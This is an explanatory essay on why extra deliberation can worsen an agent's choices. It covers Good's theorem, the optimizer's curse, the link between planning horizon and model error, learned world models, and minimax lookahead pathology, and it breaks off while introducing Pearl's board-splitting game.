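# When more deliberation makes an agent's decisions worse

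## How could thinking more ever make a decision worse?

Deliberation is any computation an agent performs between receiving a problem and acting on it. A chess program deliberates when it examines lines of play before moving, a warehouse robot when it plans a route, and a person when she compares two flats before renting one. More deliberation usually helps. Chess programs tend to play better when they search for longer, and someone who checks a tax return twice catches mistakes she missed the first time. But researchers in artificial intelligence, statistics, philosophy and psychology have all found exceptions.

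Language models, the programs behind chat assistants, have made this a practical question. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long one. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer one question. Researchers often measure it in reasoning tokens, the fragments of words that make up the chain of thought.

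"You think too much" can mean three things. The first is that the time spent thinking outweighs the improvement, as when a chess player finds a slightly better move and then loses on time. The second is that the thinking adds nothing, as when she spends ten minutes confirming the move she was going to make anyway. Both are complaints about wasted time, which a player with no clock and nothing else to do could ignore. The third is that the thinking makes the choice itself worse, as when she thinks for ten more minutes and, with no time pressure, settles on a worse move than her first. This is puzzling because a short proof in decision theory shows that extra deliberation cannot be expected to worsen the choices of an agent that reasons ideally.

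Deliberation does harm, in the sense that needs explaining, when the actions an agent chooses after it are worth less on average than the actions it would have chosen without it. Any sensible procedure sometimes ends badly. A doctor who orders one more test will occasionally get a false result and choose the wrong treatment, but ordering the test isn't a mistake if patients as a whole get better treatment because of it. Similarly, one story about a person who reconsidered and regretted it is very weak evidence that reconsidering hurts.

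### The proof that free thinking cannot be expected to hurt

The proof began as an answer to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked in 1957 why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells his example. A bettor knows that the champion jockey will ride a horse named Eclipse, and that gives Eclipse some probability of winning. If she also considers everything else she knows about the race, she gets another probability. On the view Ayer was attacking, each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, which leaves open why she should base her bet on the second.

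The statistician I. J. Good replied in a 1967 note that the second number leads to better bets. If looking takes no money, time or effort, a coherent agent expects to do at least as well by looking before it chooses. Torsell recounts that, before Good, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage had proved a version in his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

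The argument goes like this. An agent has several possible acts and can either choose among them now or first make a free observation. If it chooses now, it must settle on one act for all the results that the observation might have had, so it takes the act with the best average. If it waits, it can take the best act for each result separately. Write V for the expected payoff of an act once the result is in, and E for the average over possible results. Then

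E[max V] ≥ max E[V]

where "max" picks out the best act. The left side is what the agent expects from waiting and the right side is what it expects from choosing now. The inequality holds because the waiting agent can always fall back on the act it would have taken anyway. If it did so whatever the result, it would earn exactly the right-hand side. For each result the best act is at least as good as the fallback, so the average cannot be lower. It is higher as soon as some result that might really occur would make the agent strictly prefer a different act. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the argument to observations that leave the agent unsure of what it has learned.

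The step from Good's theorem to deliberation is less obvious than it looks, because thinking, unlike observation, brings in no outside information. Standard decision theory assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, so such an agent would learn nothing from a calculation. *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents* (Tash, 1994) discusses an example that the philosopher Ian Hacking gave in 1967. An agent must bet on which of two products is larger, where each is the product of two five-digit binary numbers. The numbers determine the answer, but an agent that has not done the multiplication is uncertain, has rough guesses about the odds, and can ask whether the work is worth the trouble. For that agent, the multiplication resembles an experiment, because it has several possible results and the agent's bet depends on which one it gets.

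Researchers call this metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to 1968, when James Matheson showed that choosing which computations to do is itself a decision problem and Good independently proposed controlling chess search in that way. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea for game-playing and search programs in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Their central quantity is the value of computation, which is how much a further computation is expected to improve the chosen action, minus the computation's cost. An agent guided by this quantity keeps computing while some computation has positive value and then takes the action that looks best, a rule stated formally in *Learning to select computations* (2017).

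Good's argument applies to computation almost word for word, and *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) gives a recent version. Leaving aside the time and resources it uses, a computation never has negative value, because the agent can ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. Choosing again in light of each possible result is at least as good as that.

It also follows that a computation is useful only if it changes the choice. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell 2013, the online reissue of a 1990 paper) describes an Othello program built on this principle. When the program decides whether to examine the positions that follow a move other than its current best, it counts only the cases in which that move would turn out to be better, weighted by how much better. It played eight games against a standard depth-six search that used the same rule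 for scoring positions. Russell's program won six of them while examining about 76,000 positions, against 4.6 million for its opponent. Eight games are few, and Russell called the results preliminary. Still, the sixty-to-one gap suggests that most of the standard program's search made no difference to its moves, though not that it made them worse.

### An example with numbers

Suppose an agent has to choose between two options. Option A is worth 10 for certain. Option B's value follows a normal distribution with mean 9 and standard deviation 2. Before choosing, the agent can run a free computation that returns B's true value plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 6. Without the computation, the agent takes A and gets 10.

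If the agent runs the computation and believes the result, it takes B whenever the result exceeds 10, which happens in about 44% of runs. In those runs the result averages about 14.7, but B is worth only about 9.57 on average, less than the certain 10 the agent gives up. Across all runs the agent earns about 9.81, which is 0.19 less than it would have earned without thinking, even though the computation carries no penalty.

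An agent that knows how noisy the computation is discounts the result. B's own variance is 4 and the error's variance is 36, so on average only 4/40, or a tenth, of the difference between the result and 9 comes from B itself. The agent should therefore estimate B as 9 plus a tenth of that difference. A result of 15 raises the estimate only to 9.6, so the agent stays with A. It takes B only when the result exceeds 19, and this policy earns about 10.02 on average.

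| What the agent does | How often it takes B | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Does not compute | never | 10.00 |
| Computes and takes the result at face value | 44% of runs | 9.81 |
| Computes and discounts the result for its error | 6% of runs | 10.02 |

Doing it properly gains little, about 0.015 before rounding, and even an error-free computation would raise the average only to about 10.40. In more than 40% of the runs in which the careful agent switches to B, B turns out to be worth less than 10, even though the agent's policy is good.

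This example can illustrate all three complaints about thinking too much. If the computation subtracted 0.05 from the payoff, the careful agent would lose more than it gained by computing. If A's payoff were 20, no plausible result would change the choice, so the computation would add nothing. The harm appears only in the middle row of the table.

The computation in that row is unbiased, since its results average 9, exactly what B is worth on average. The agent's decisions get worse because it acts on the result only when the result is high, and high results contain more than their share of upward errors (decision analysts call the general tendency the optimizer's curse). Taking results at face value isn't always harmful. If the error had a standard deviation of 1, the credulous agent and the careful one would both earn about 10.32. The credulous agent breaks even when the standard deviation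 reaches about 3.3 and loses beyond that. The same habit can therefore work well on easier problems and fail on a harder one, where the agent's computations are less reliable.

An agent in the middle row can either learn to discount or stop computing. Discounting is better by 0.015. But an agent that doesn't know how large the error is, or can't act on that knowledge, cannot discount and does better not to compute. For such an agent "think less" is sound advice, although it doesn't fix the underlying defect.

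### What the proof takes for granted

The proof needs an agent that meets four conditions:

- It weighs each result by how reliable that result is.
- Its beliefs fit the world in which it collects its payoffs.
- It holds sensible expectations about computations it has not yet run.
- Its thinking changes neither the problem nor the way other people behave towards it.

An agent that weighs a computation's results by their reliability must know, for every state the world might be in, how likely the computation is to return each answer. Working programs often use rough estimates instead. Decision-Theoretic A*, an early search algorithm by Russell and Wefald, chose its computations using utility estimates that, as *A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search* (2015) notes, cannot obey the standard axioms of probability and utility. The guarantee does not cover such a program, however well it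 performs. An agent also cannot avoid the difficulty by first computing the ideal way to compute. Tuisov observes that solving the equations for the ideal allocation of computation is generally as hard as solving the original problem.

The condition that the agent's probabilities fit the world is easy to miss, because "expected" in the theorem means expected by the agent's own probabilities. In the choice between A and B, suppose the agent has perfect technique but one false belief. It thinks the computation's error has a standard deviation of 1, when the true figure is 6. It discounts each result exactly as a 1-unit error would require. Before it starts, it expects to earn about 10.32, but it will average about 9.83, nearly as bad as the agent that did no discounting. Its reasoning contains no mistake for it to find, and by its own probabilities the computation was worth running. In *The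 Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms concludes only that coherence obliges an agent to *believe* in the value of knowledge. Whether the knowledge will improve its decisions depends on whether its probabilities are any good.

Skyrms also stated the condition on expectations exactly, calling it condition M. If the agent supposes that it will put the chance of rain at 80% once it has finished thinking, then on that supposition it should also put the chance at 80% now. That is, the agent trusts the opinions it expects its thinking to produce. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem follows from this condition whatever prompts the change of mind, whether an experiment, a vague impression, or nothing external, as when someone sits and thinks until they realize something. Applied to deliberation, condition M has two parts. The process must be unbiased, so an agent cannot adopt a way of thinking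 designed to produce good news. Its results must also be uncertain beforehand, because an agent that knew what opinion it would reach would already hold it.

His example of a failure is Ulysses and the sirens. Ulysses foresees that after hearing the song he will think the rocks harmless, and that they will be as dangerous as ever. He does not trust this future opinion, so he has himself tied to the mast, and Good's theorem gives him no reason to listen with his hands free. The agent that takes noisy results at face value is in a similar position without knowing it. Supposing that its later estimate of B will be 15, it should expect B to be worth 9.6. Its later estimates are correct on average, since they average 9, but it still fails condition M because that requires them to be correct given each result.

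Thinking can make a decision worse by changing the options. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. He lights it to make sure it is dry, which uses it up. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and could first find out who the murderer is. Finding out would take no time or effort, but it would spoil the novel, which is otherwise the better option. A commenter on Schwarz's essay replied that reading a spoiled novel is a different act from reading an unspoiled one. That seems right, and it explains why finding out makes the decision worse, since the reader can no longer choose to read the novel unspoiled.

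Skyrms adds a requirement specific to deliberation, that it must end in a choice. He imagines a demon who predicts which of two boxes a person will take and puts money under the other, either $1,000 under box A or $1,100 under box B. The demon also punishes anyone who tosses a coin. The person leans towards B, but that is a sign that the money is under A, so she leans towards A, which is a sign that it is under B. She may keep switching for ever. If there is a real chance of getting stuck like this, picking a box at once can be the better plan. Skyrms does not count this against Good's theorem, because the theorem compares choosing now with choosing later, and someone who reconsiders endlessly never chooses.

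Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem holds when somebody has predicted the agent's behaviour. Skyrms holds that it fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an act by what the act is a sign of, but survives in causal decision theory, which rates an act by what it brings about. Schwarz thinks it can fail in causal decision theory too. In one of his counterexamples, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes a person will take if she has no evidence either way, and has put $1 in that box. Someone who saw where the money went offers her a note naming the box, and she is 90% confident that the note is true. If she leaves it unread, she gets the dollar. If she reads it, she will follow it and can expect 90 cents. The example is contrived, since it needs a psychologist who has studied the chooser, but it shows how new evidence can displace better information that was already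 built into her unreflective choice in a form she could not inspect.

### When others watch the agent calculate

Other people may also respond to the thinking itself. Suppose a woman phones a friend at three in the morning and asks for a lift to the hospital. The friend asks how far it is, works out how much sleep she will lose, and then says yes. She does the same favour as if she had agreed at once, but she has also shown that she might have refused if it meant losing more sleep.

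*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) models this situation and finds that evolution can favour people who help without looking at the cost, because others can rely on them even when the cost is high. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) reports a similar result for one-off encounters, where not looking shows that a large temptation will not sway the helper.

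The experimental support is thinner. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two economic games. In one, players chose whether to find out the exact cost of cooperating; in the other, the experimenters measured how long players spent considering it. The paper concludes that people try to look trustworthy by cooperating without calculating the cost. But the replication atlas run by FORRT, a project for open and reproducible research, lists only one attempt to repeat the study, from 2024, and records that it failed.

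Even if the effect is real, it is a special case. The friend on the phone was worse off because someone could hear her calculating, not because calculating led her to a worse decision. She would have avoided the problem by doing the sum silently and quickly, so this kind of harm is little evidence about the quality of the thinking.

### Where real agents fall short

The more common failures happen in private, and they break different conditions.

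A planner with an inaccurate model of its surroundings can calculate without error and still choose a plan that is best only according to that model. A more thorough plan relies more heavily on the model's inaccurate beliefs.

A game program that searches many moves ahead has to estimate the value of the positions where the search stops. It does this with an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position without searching further. Standard search then passes those scores back towards the current move as if they were exact, so at every level it repeats the mistake of taking estimates at face value. An agent that scores thousands of candidates and picks the one with the highest score makes the same mistake in a single step. If the score is only a stand-in for what the agent wants, the agent is also wrong about what the score measures.

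It is harder to say which condition fails in reasoning models. Tuisov's proof depends on the agent being free to disregard a result. A language model has no separate stage for this. Everything it writes, including its mistakes, becomes part of the input for what it writes next. It can write that an earlier step was wrong, but it won't necessarily give the step and the correction the right weight. Its estimates of how much another thousand tokens would help may also be poor, and any rule for stopping would depend on those estimates.

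People can also weigh reasons badly, for instance by giving too much weight to those that come easily to mind or are easy to put into words. A witness who describes a face before trying to pick it out of a line-up may go wrong in a different way. If describing the face alters her memory of it, her thinking has changed the problem she has to solve, much as Costello's test changed the match.

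## When does a shorter planning horizon give a better plan?

A planner that works from an inaccurate model can sometimes do better by looking less far ahead. Suppose a taxi driver is offered two fares, and the northbound one pays £1 more than the southbound one. After either trip, she has an even chance of ending up near a busy rank, where the rest of her shift will be worth £10 more than elsewhere. Both trips leave her with the same prospects for the rest of her shift, so she should go north for the extra £1.

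But she has to estimate these chances from past trips. If she ignores the rest of the shift, she always goes north, which is the right choice. If she plans for the whole shift, she goes south whenever her estimated chance of reaching the rank is more than ten percentage points higher that way. With five past trips each way, luck alone produces such a gap 38% of the time. This falls to 21% with 20 trips each way and 7% with 100.

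Ignoring the future can also lead to worse decisions. If southbound trips really reached the rank 80% of the time, going south would be worth £2 more overall. A driver who looked only at the fare would always choose wrongly, while one who planned for the whole shift using records of 20 trips in each direction would choose correctly about nine times in ten. The best horizon depends on how good her records are and how much her choice affects what happens later.

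### The task's horizon and the planner's horizon

Researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes, which have a set of states (where the taxi might be), a set of actions (the fares she might take), a reward for each action in each state, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and planning means looking for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

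That total usually gives less weight to later rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% of its value and one a hundred steps away for almost nothing. At γ = 0.99, the figures are 90% and 37%. The planning horizon is roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

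*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two discount factors. The task sets γ_eval, which determines how much later rewards count towards the agent's actual performance. The designer chooses γ, which the planner uses to compute a policy. Designers had long set γ below γ_eval to save computation, accepting a somewhat worse plan. Jiang and colleagues showed that when the planner has to estimate its model from data, a lower γ can produce a better plan even with unlimited computation.

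Planning loss is how much less the planner's policy earns than the best possible policy, measured from the starting state where the gap is largest. The planner computes its policy from its estimated model using γ, but both policies are evaluated in the true environment using γ_eval.

The planner in this analysis treats its estimated model as exactly right, a practice called certainty equivalence. This is the same mistake made by the agent in the previous section that treated a noisy result as exact, so Good's theorem does not apply to the planner.

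### Why a longer horizon makes overfitting easier

Jiang and colleagues explain the harm by counting the policies that the planner might choose. Suppose the rewards are known and the transition probabilities could be anything. At a given γ, only some policies are optimal under at least one choice of transition probabilities. Their first theorem describes how the set of these policies grows with γ.

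At γ = 0, only one policy can be optimal, barring ties. It takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state. The transition probabilities don't affect this choice, so errors in them can't make the plan worse.

Raising γ never removes a policy from the set of policies that are optimal in some environment. Suppose a policy is optimal in one environment at γ = 0.5. In a slow version of that environment, every action leaves the agent where it is with probability 8/9 and otherwise works as before. At γ = 0.9, every policy is worth exactly five times as much in the slow version as in the original at γ = 0.5, so the same policy is still optimal.

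When γ is close enough to 1, many policies are each optimal in some environment. For a given policy, we can construct an environment in which following it leads to the highest-reward state forever, while any departure leads to a lower-reward state forever. Over a long enough horizon, that difference outweighs any immediate reward. The construction fixes the action in only two states, so with |A| actions and |S| states it covers at least |A|^(|S|−2) of the |A|^|S| policies. With 2 actions and 10 states, that is at least 256 of 1,024. Jiang and colleagues call this "almost all" policies, although 256 is only a quarter of them. But their bound on planning loss depends on the logarithm of the number of policies, and the logarithm of 256 is four-fifths that of 1,024.

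The argument is based on an analogy with supervised learning, in which a program fits a rule to examples. A curve with enough bends can pass through every point in a small sample and still predict new points badly, because it has fitted the noise in the sample. This is called overfitting, and the usual remedies are more data or a smaller set of candidate rules. In planning, the examples are the observations used to estimate the model, and the candidate rules are the policies that could be optimal. Lowering γ reduces the number of these policies.

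### The bound on planning loss

The second theorem limits how large the planning loss can be. Suppose the planner knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R_max, and has seen the outcome of each action in each state n times. Then, with probability at least 1−δ, the planning loss is no more than

(γ_eval − γ) / ((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)) × R_max + 2R_max / (1−γ)² × √( ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n )

where |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The part before the plus sign is the cost of short-sightedness, which falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The part after it is the cost of model error, which grows with γ and shrinks as the data accumulate.

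The number of policies matters because the planner picks the one with the highest estimated value. Its estimate for any single policy chosen in advance is probably close to the truth. But the more policies it compares, the more likely it is that at least one looks much better than it is, so a guarantee about the policy it picks has to hold for all of them.

The guarantee is loose. The table gives the bound for a problem with 10 states, 2 actions, rewards up to 1, γ_eval = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, allowing for all 1,024 policies.

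| Planner's γ | Horizon in steps | Bound with 20 observations per action and state | Bound with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 103 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 207 | 95 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 11,700 | 522 |

No policy can lose more than 100, because a reward of 1 at every step forever totals 100 at γ_eval = 0.99. With 20 observations, the bound therefore rules out practically nothing, and it only rises as the horizon lengthens. With 10,000 observations, it dips at an intermediate horizon, but only to 95. For a problem of this size, an intermediate γ gives the lowest bound only if n is between about 110 and 1.1 million. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) also found the dip only in a limited range, although their lower limit of 50,000 is far higher than the formula implies.

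The theorem explains why there is a trade-off and why more data should favour a longer horizon, but it doesn't predict how much a real planner will lose or which horizon will work best for it.

### What the simulations found

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to five of the ten states, with random probabilities, and the average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. For each problem they drew many datasets, each containing 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs of random actions, and estimated a model from each one. They then planned with values of γ from 0 to 0.99 and measured each policy's loss in the true problem at γ_eval = 0.99.

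As γ rose from 0, planning loss fell to a minimum and then rose again. With more data, the whole curve dropped and its minimum moved to a higher γ. A separate plot shows a pattern typical of overfitting. As γ rose, the policy's value in the estimated model kept improving, while its value in the true problem improved and then declined.

Averaged over all the problems, the best γ stayed surprisingly low, between about 0.4 and 0.65, even with 50 runs of ten steps each. A γ in that range gives a horizon of less than three steps, on a task that counts rewards over about a hundred. The harm was modest, however. In the problem that Jiang and colleagues plotted in detail, the loss stayed below about 5, while policies in these problems typically earn 70 or more.

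The pattern also appeared in a planner with a perfect simulator. UCT is a search method that plays out many imagined sequences of actions from the current state and concentrates on the promising ones. Jiang and colleagues ran it on RockSample, a standard test problem in which a rover looks for valuable rocks, with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 imagined sequences per decision. In each case, sequences of intermediate length earned the most reward, and the best length grew with the number of sequences. Even with an accurate simulator, a limited number of samples gave the planner only a rough picture of the future. Adding sequences improved the rover's choices, but lengthening them without adding more could make its choices worse, even though both took extra computation.

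### Problems that reward short horizons

Random problems of this sort suit short-sighted planners. Each action can send the agent to any of half the states, so after a few steps its position depends little on its first action. A planner therefore loses little by ignoring the distant future, since it has little control over it anyway.

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, make this precise with two quantities from earlier work by Nan Jiang, Satinder Singh and Ambuj Tewari. The first is how much better it is to be in the best state than in the worst, and the second is how much the choice of action changes the probabilities of the next state. If either is zero, an agent loses nothing by considering only the immediate reward. A shop that recommends products to unrelated visitors is close to this case, because today's recommendation doesn't affect who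 comes tomorrow.

Any problem with finitely many states and actions also has a Blackwell discount factor, above which the optimal policy stops changing. A planner that uses a higher discount factor than this gains nothing, even with a perfect model. If the model is imperfect, the higher discount factor also gives its errors more influence on the plan.

Lefebvre and Durand argue that shorter horizons are more attractive when the agent can't see which state it is in. In 10,000 random ten-state problems, they merged states to leave the agent with from one to ten distinguishable situations. The fewer it could distinguish, the lower the Blackwell discount factor tended to be. An agent that could not tell any states apart had no reason to look beyond the immediate reward.

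They also trained agents on CartPole, a simulation in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. With accurate sensors, the longest horizon they tried gave the best results, which is a reason not to adopt short horizons by default. With moderate sensor noise a shorter horizon could do better, and with heavy noise no horizon worked. These results are weaker evidence about planning, because the training method, PPO, learns a policy directly from experience and does not plan with a model.

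### Other ways to restrain a planner

If overfitting is the problem, a shorter horizon should be only one of several remedies. Arumugam and colleagues, who call it "planner overfitting", tested two others.

One method was to plan as if a random action would sometimes replace the chosen one. A policy that has to work despite random actions is harder to tailor to quirks in the model. On the same kind of ten-state problem, moderate amounts of assumed randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as the data grew. The curves were almost a mirror image of those for γ. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that this method and a shorter horizon may work in the same way, because random actions make the distant future harder to predict and so reduce its weight in the plan.

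The other remedy kept the horizon fixed and limited the size of the network that controls the agent. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to touch down gently on a target. Arumugam and colleagues trained a neural network on 40,000 recorded episodes to predict the craft's motion, then trained a second network, with between 1 and 2,000 internal units, to land the craft in that learned simulation. Larger networks landed better in the learned simulation, but in Lunar Lander itself, performance declined beyond about 250 units.

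This is the clearest sign that overfitting can do harm even when the horizon stays the same. A larger network can represent more complex policies, including ones that succeed only because of errors in the learned simulation.

### Compounding error and overfitting

*POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) attributes the original result to compounding error instead. A planner uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so the model's errors accumulate along the planned path, and a shorter path accumulates fewer of them.

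Compounding error and overfitting both get worse as the horizon lengthens, but only overfitting requires the planner to choose between plans. Compounding error affects even a single fixed plan. If a robot has to carry out a set list of movements, its forecast of where it will be after the twentieth is likely to be less accurate than its forecast of where it will be after the second. Overfitting arises when the planner compares many plans and picks one whose forecast is too favourable. Compounding error makes this worse, because the larger errors in longer forecasts can make the chosen plan look better than it is.

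The bound of Jiang and colleagues depends on both the length of the horizon and the number of candidate policies. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.99 multiplies the factor 1/(1−γ)² by 2,500, while raising the number of candidate policies from one to all 1,024 increases the bound's model-error term by only 43%. Although Jiang and colleagues present the policy count as their new contribution, nearly all the growth in the bound comes from the length of the horizon. The bound is too loose to show which effect matters more in practice.

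Arumugam and colleagues generated random transition probabilities for ten-state problems and counted how many different policies turned out to be optimal. The number rose gradually with γ, but their fitted curve reaches only about 20 at γ = 0.99, far fewer than the 256 or more that the theorem allows when the transition probabilities can be anything. This count doesn't settle the question either, because a planner can still pick the wrong policy from 20 candidates.

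Khetarpal and colleagues also varied the quality of the model directly, for an agent that faces a series of similar tasks and can reuse what it learned from earlier ones. In one demonstration, they blended a model estimated from a few observations with the true average model for the family of tasks. Giving more weight to the true average reduced the planning loss and lengthened the best horizon. Both explanations predict this, because a better model has smaller errors to accumulate or exploit.

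### Horizons in learned world models

Recent planners often use a world model, a neural network that learns to predict the consequences of actions. Most of these models convert each observation into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict future latent states. *HaM-World* (2026) describes one such model and compares it with two earlier ones, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, on simulated robot tasks.

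Prediction errors grew at very different rates across the three models. On a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, HaM-World's squared prediction error rose from 1.21 at three steps to 2.74 at seven. DreamerV3's rose from 13.29 to 24.63, but TD-MPC2's rose only from 4.28 to 4.47. Each model's error is measured in its own latent state, so the growth is more informative than the level. HaM-World had the lowest error of the three on all four main tasks at three steps, but it no longer had the lowest on any of them at twenty.

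The planner in *HaM-World* normally looks six steps ahead. It samples 128 sequences of actions, keeps the 16 that score best, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats. It then carries out the first action and plans again from the new state. *HaM-World* reports that extending the horizon past a point between 6 and 14 steps reduced the reward on three of the four tasks, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long.

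Compounding error is only one plausible cause. A longer plan also contains more actions to choose, so the planner explores the possibilities less thoroughly unless it samples more sequences. In addition, this planner adds an estimate of the final state's long-term value to every sequence. Shortening the horizon therefore makes it rely less on step-by-step prediction and more on that estimate, which has errors of its own, whereas lowering γ makes it discount later rewards more heavily. The test also covers only one design, assessed by its own developers.

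### Is the model, the objective or the horizon at fault?

A planner may fail at distant goals even with a suitable horizon. The evidence comes from planning with LeWorldModel in TwoRoom, a simple environment where a dot has to reach a goal in one of two rooms joined by a door. LeWorldModel is a world model that turns each image into 192 numbers. The planner considers 25-step action sequences and prefers the one whose predicted final image is closest to an image of the goal, measured by the squared distance between the two lists of numbers.

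Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt this system and found that it reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Accuracy at predicting the next step didn't explain the drop. On distant goals, planning with the two most accurate of three trained versions ended farther from the goal than choosing actions at random.

A follow-up paper, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026), tested the obvious explanation, compounding error. Singh fed recorded actions to the version with the 26% success rate and compared its predictions with what had happened. Even 75 steps ahead, its error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved. The planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead, well within that range.

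The objective was at fault. The squared distance between images rose with the dot's real distance from the goal at short range, levelled off beyond about 80 units, and fell slightly beyond about 120. A dot far from its goal could therefore improve its score by moving farther away. Consistent with this, 26 of the 37 unsuccessful attempts ended farther from the goal than they began.

Singh then kept the same world model but replaced the score with one from a small network trained to estimate how many steps separate two images. Success on goals 100 steps away rose from 26% to 98%, the same as on goals 25 steps away. A score based on the straight-line distance between positions reached 88%. The step estimate reflected straight-line distance less accurately but travel distance better, because it was about 24% higher for pairs of points on opposite sides of the wall.

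None of this contradicts Jiang and colleagues, because Singh varied the distance to the goal and kept the planning horizon at 25 steps. The experiment shows that poor results on distant goals are not, by themselves, evidence of a bad model or an overlong horizon, but it doesn't show that longer horizons are safe. The study is also small, with one toy environment, one training run per version and 50 goals per test.

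The same method can be used more widely to find out why a planner does badly. Replaying recorded actions tests the model independently of the planner's choices, and scoring real outcomes tests the objective independently of the model's predictions. If neither test finds a problem, the remaining possible causes are the search and the horizon. In the problems that Jiang and colleagues studied, the objective was correct but the model was inaccurate. Shortening the horizon reduced the harm from the model's errors, but would have been unnecessary with enough data.

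Sometimes more than one part is at fault. When Singh repeated the repair on the original developers' version of LeWorldModel, success on distant goals rose from 14% to 70% with the straight-line score but only to 34% with the step estimate. This version predicted less accurately, and a step estimator trained only on real images made errors 74% larger on predicted ones. Training it on predicted images as well removed most of that gap, and the 34% already includes that correction. The straight-line score, though cruder, worked better because the model's prediction errors affected it less.

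## When does looking further ahead pick worse moves?

A chess program, unlike the taxi driver, knows the rules exactly, so it can work out which position any sequence of moves will produce. But it can rarely follow every sequence to the end of the game, so it relies on its evaluation function, which is often wrong. Even so, searching deeper usually leads to better moves, but in some games it leads to worse ones.

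### How minimax search works

Minimax search chooses a move by assuming that both players will do the best they can. Suppose a program has two possible moves, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to the first move lead to positions that the evaluation function scores at +6 and −2 for the program. The replies to the second lead to +1 and +2. The opponent will presumably choose whichever reply is worse for the program. That makes the first move worth −2 and the second +1, so the program plays the second.

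A deeper search does the same over more levels. It scores the positions at the bottom and works back up, taking the highest score where the program is to move and the lowest where the opponent is. Depth counts both players' moves, so the search in this example has depth two. Minimax always finds a best move if every line reaches the end of the game. Otherwise, it relies on estimated scores and treats them as exact.

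Around 1980, Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently found games in which deeper minimax search leads to worse moves (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018, *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*). This effect, now called lookahead pathology, was surprising because chess and draughts programs had improved almost every time their designers let them search deeper.

### How errors grow on the way up

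Luštrek's *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model* gives the equations for a simple game in which every position is either won or lost for the player about to move. Suppose each position offers two moves, and the evaluation function mislabels 10% of positions, with errors that are independent and equally frequent at every depth. Suppose also that 38.2% of the positions at each level are lost, the proportion that stays the same between levels when there are two moves.

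A position is lost if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. A search that looks one move ahead recognises the loss only if it labels both positions correctly, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. So it now mislabels 19% of lost positions as won.

A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. In 76.4% of won positions, only one move wins. The search then misses the win if it mislabels the position after that move and labels the other correctly, which happens 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time. In the remaining 23.6%, both moves win, and the search misses the win only if it mislabels both resulting positions, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Altogether, 7.1% of won positions now look lost.

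The extra level has made one kind of error rarer and the other more common. Repeating the calculation gives the error rates for deeper searches. The last column shows how often the program picks the losing move when one of its two moves wins and the other loses, if it tosses a coin whenever they look equally good.

| Lookahead depth | Lost positions labelled won | Won positions labelled lost | Wrong choices |
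|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 7% | 13% |
| 3 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 4 | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| 5 | 18% | 20% | 19% |
| 6 | 36% | 12% | 24% |
| 11 | 25% | 48% | 37% |
| 16 | 95% | 3% | 49% |

By depth 16, the program's choices are about as good as coin tosses. Its search labels nearly every position as won, including 95% of those that are lost, so the labels no longer distinguish good moves from bad ones. The program would choose much better moves by relying on the labels one move ahead.

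### The board-splitting games

*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) showed that the same thing can happen in a playable game with a sensible evaluation function. Judea Pearl had invented the game to study how efficiently programs search. The board is a grid, and each square randomly contains a 1 or a 0. One player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away, then the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square is left. If it contains a 1, whoever moved last wins.

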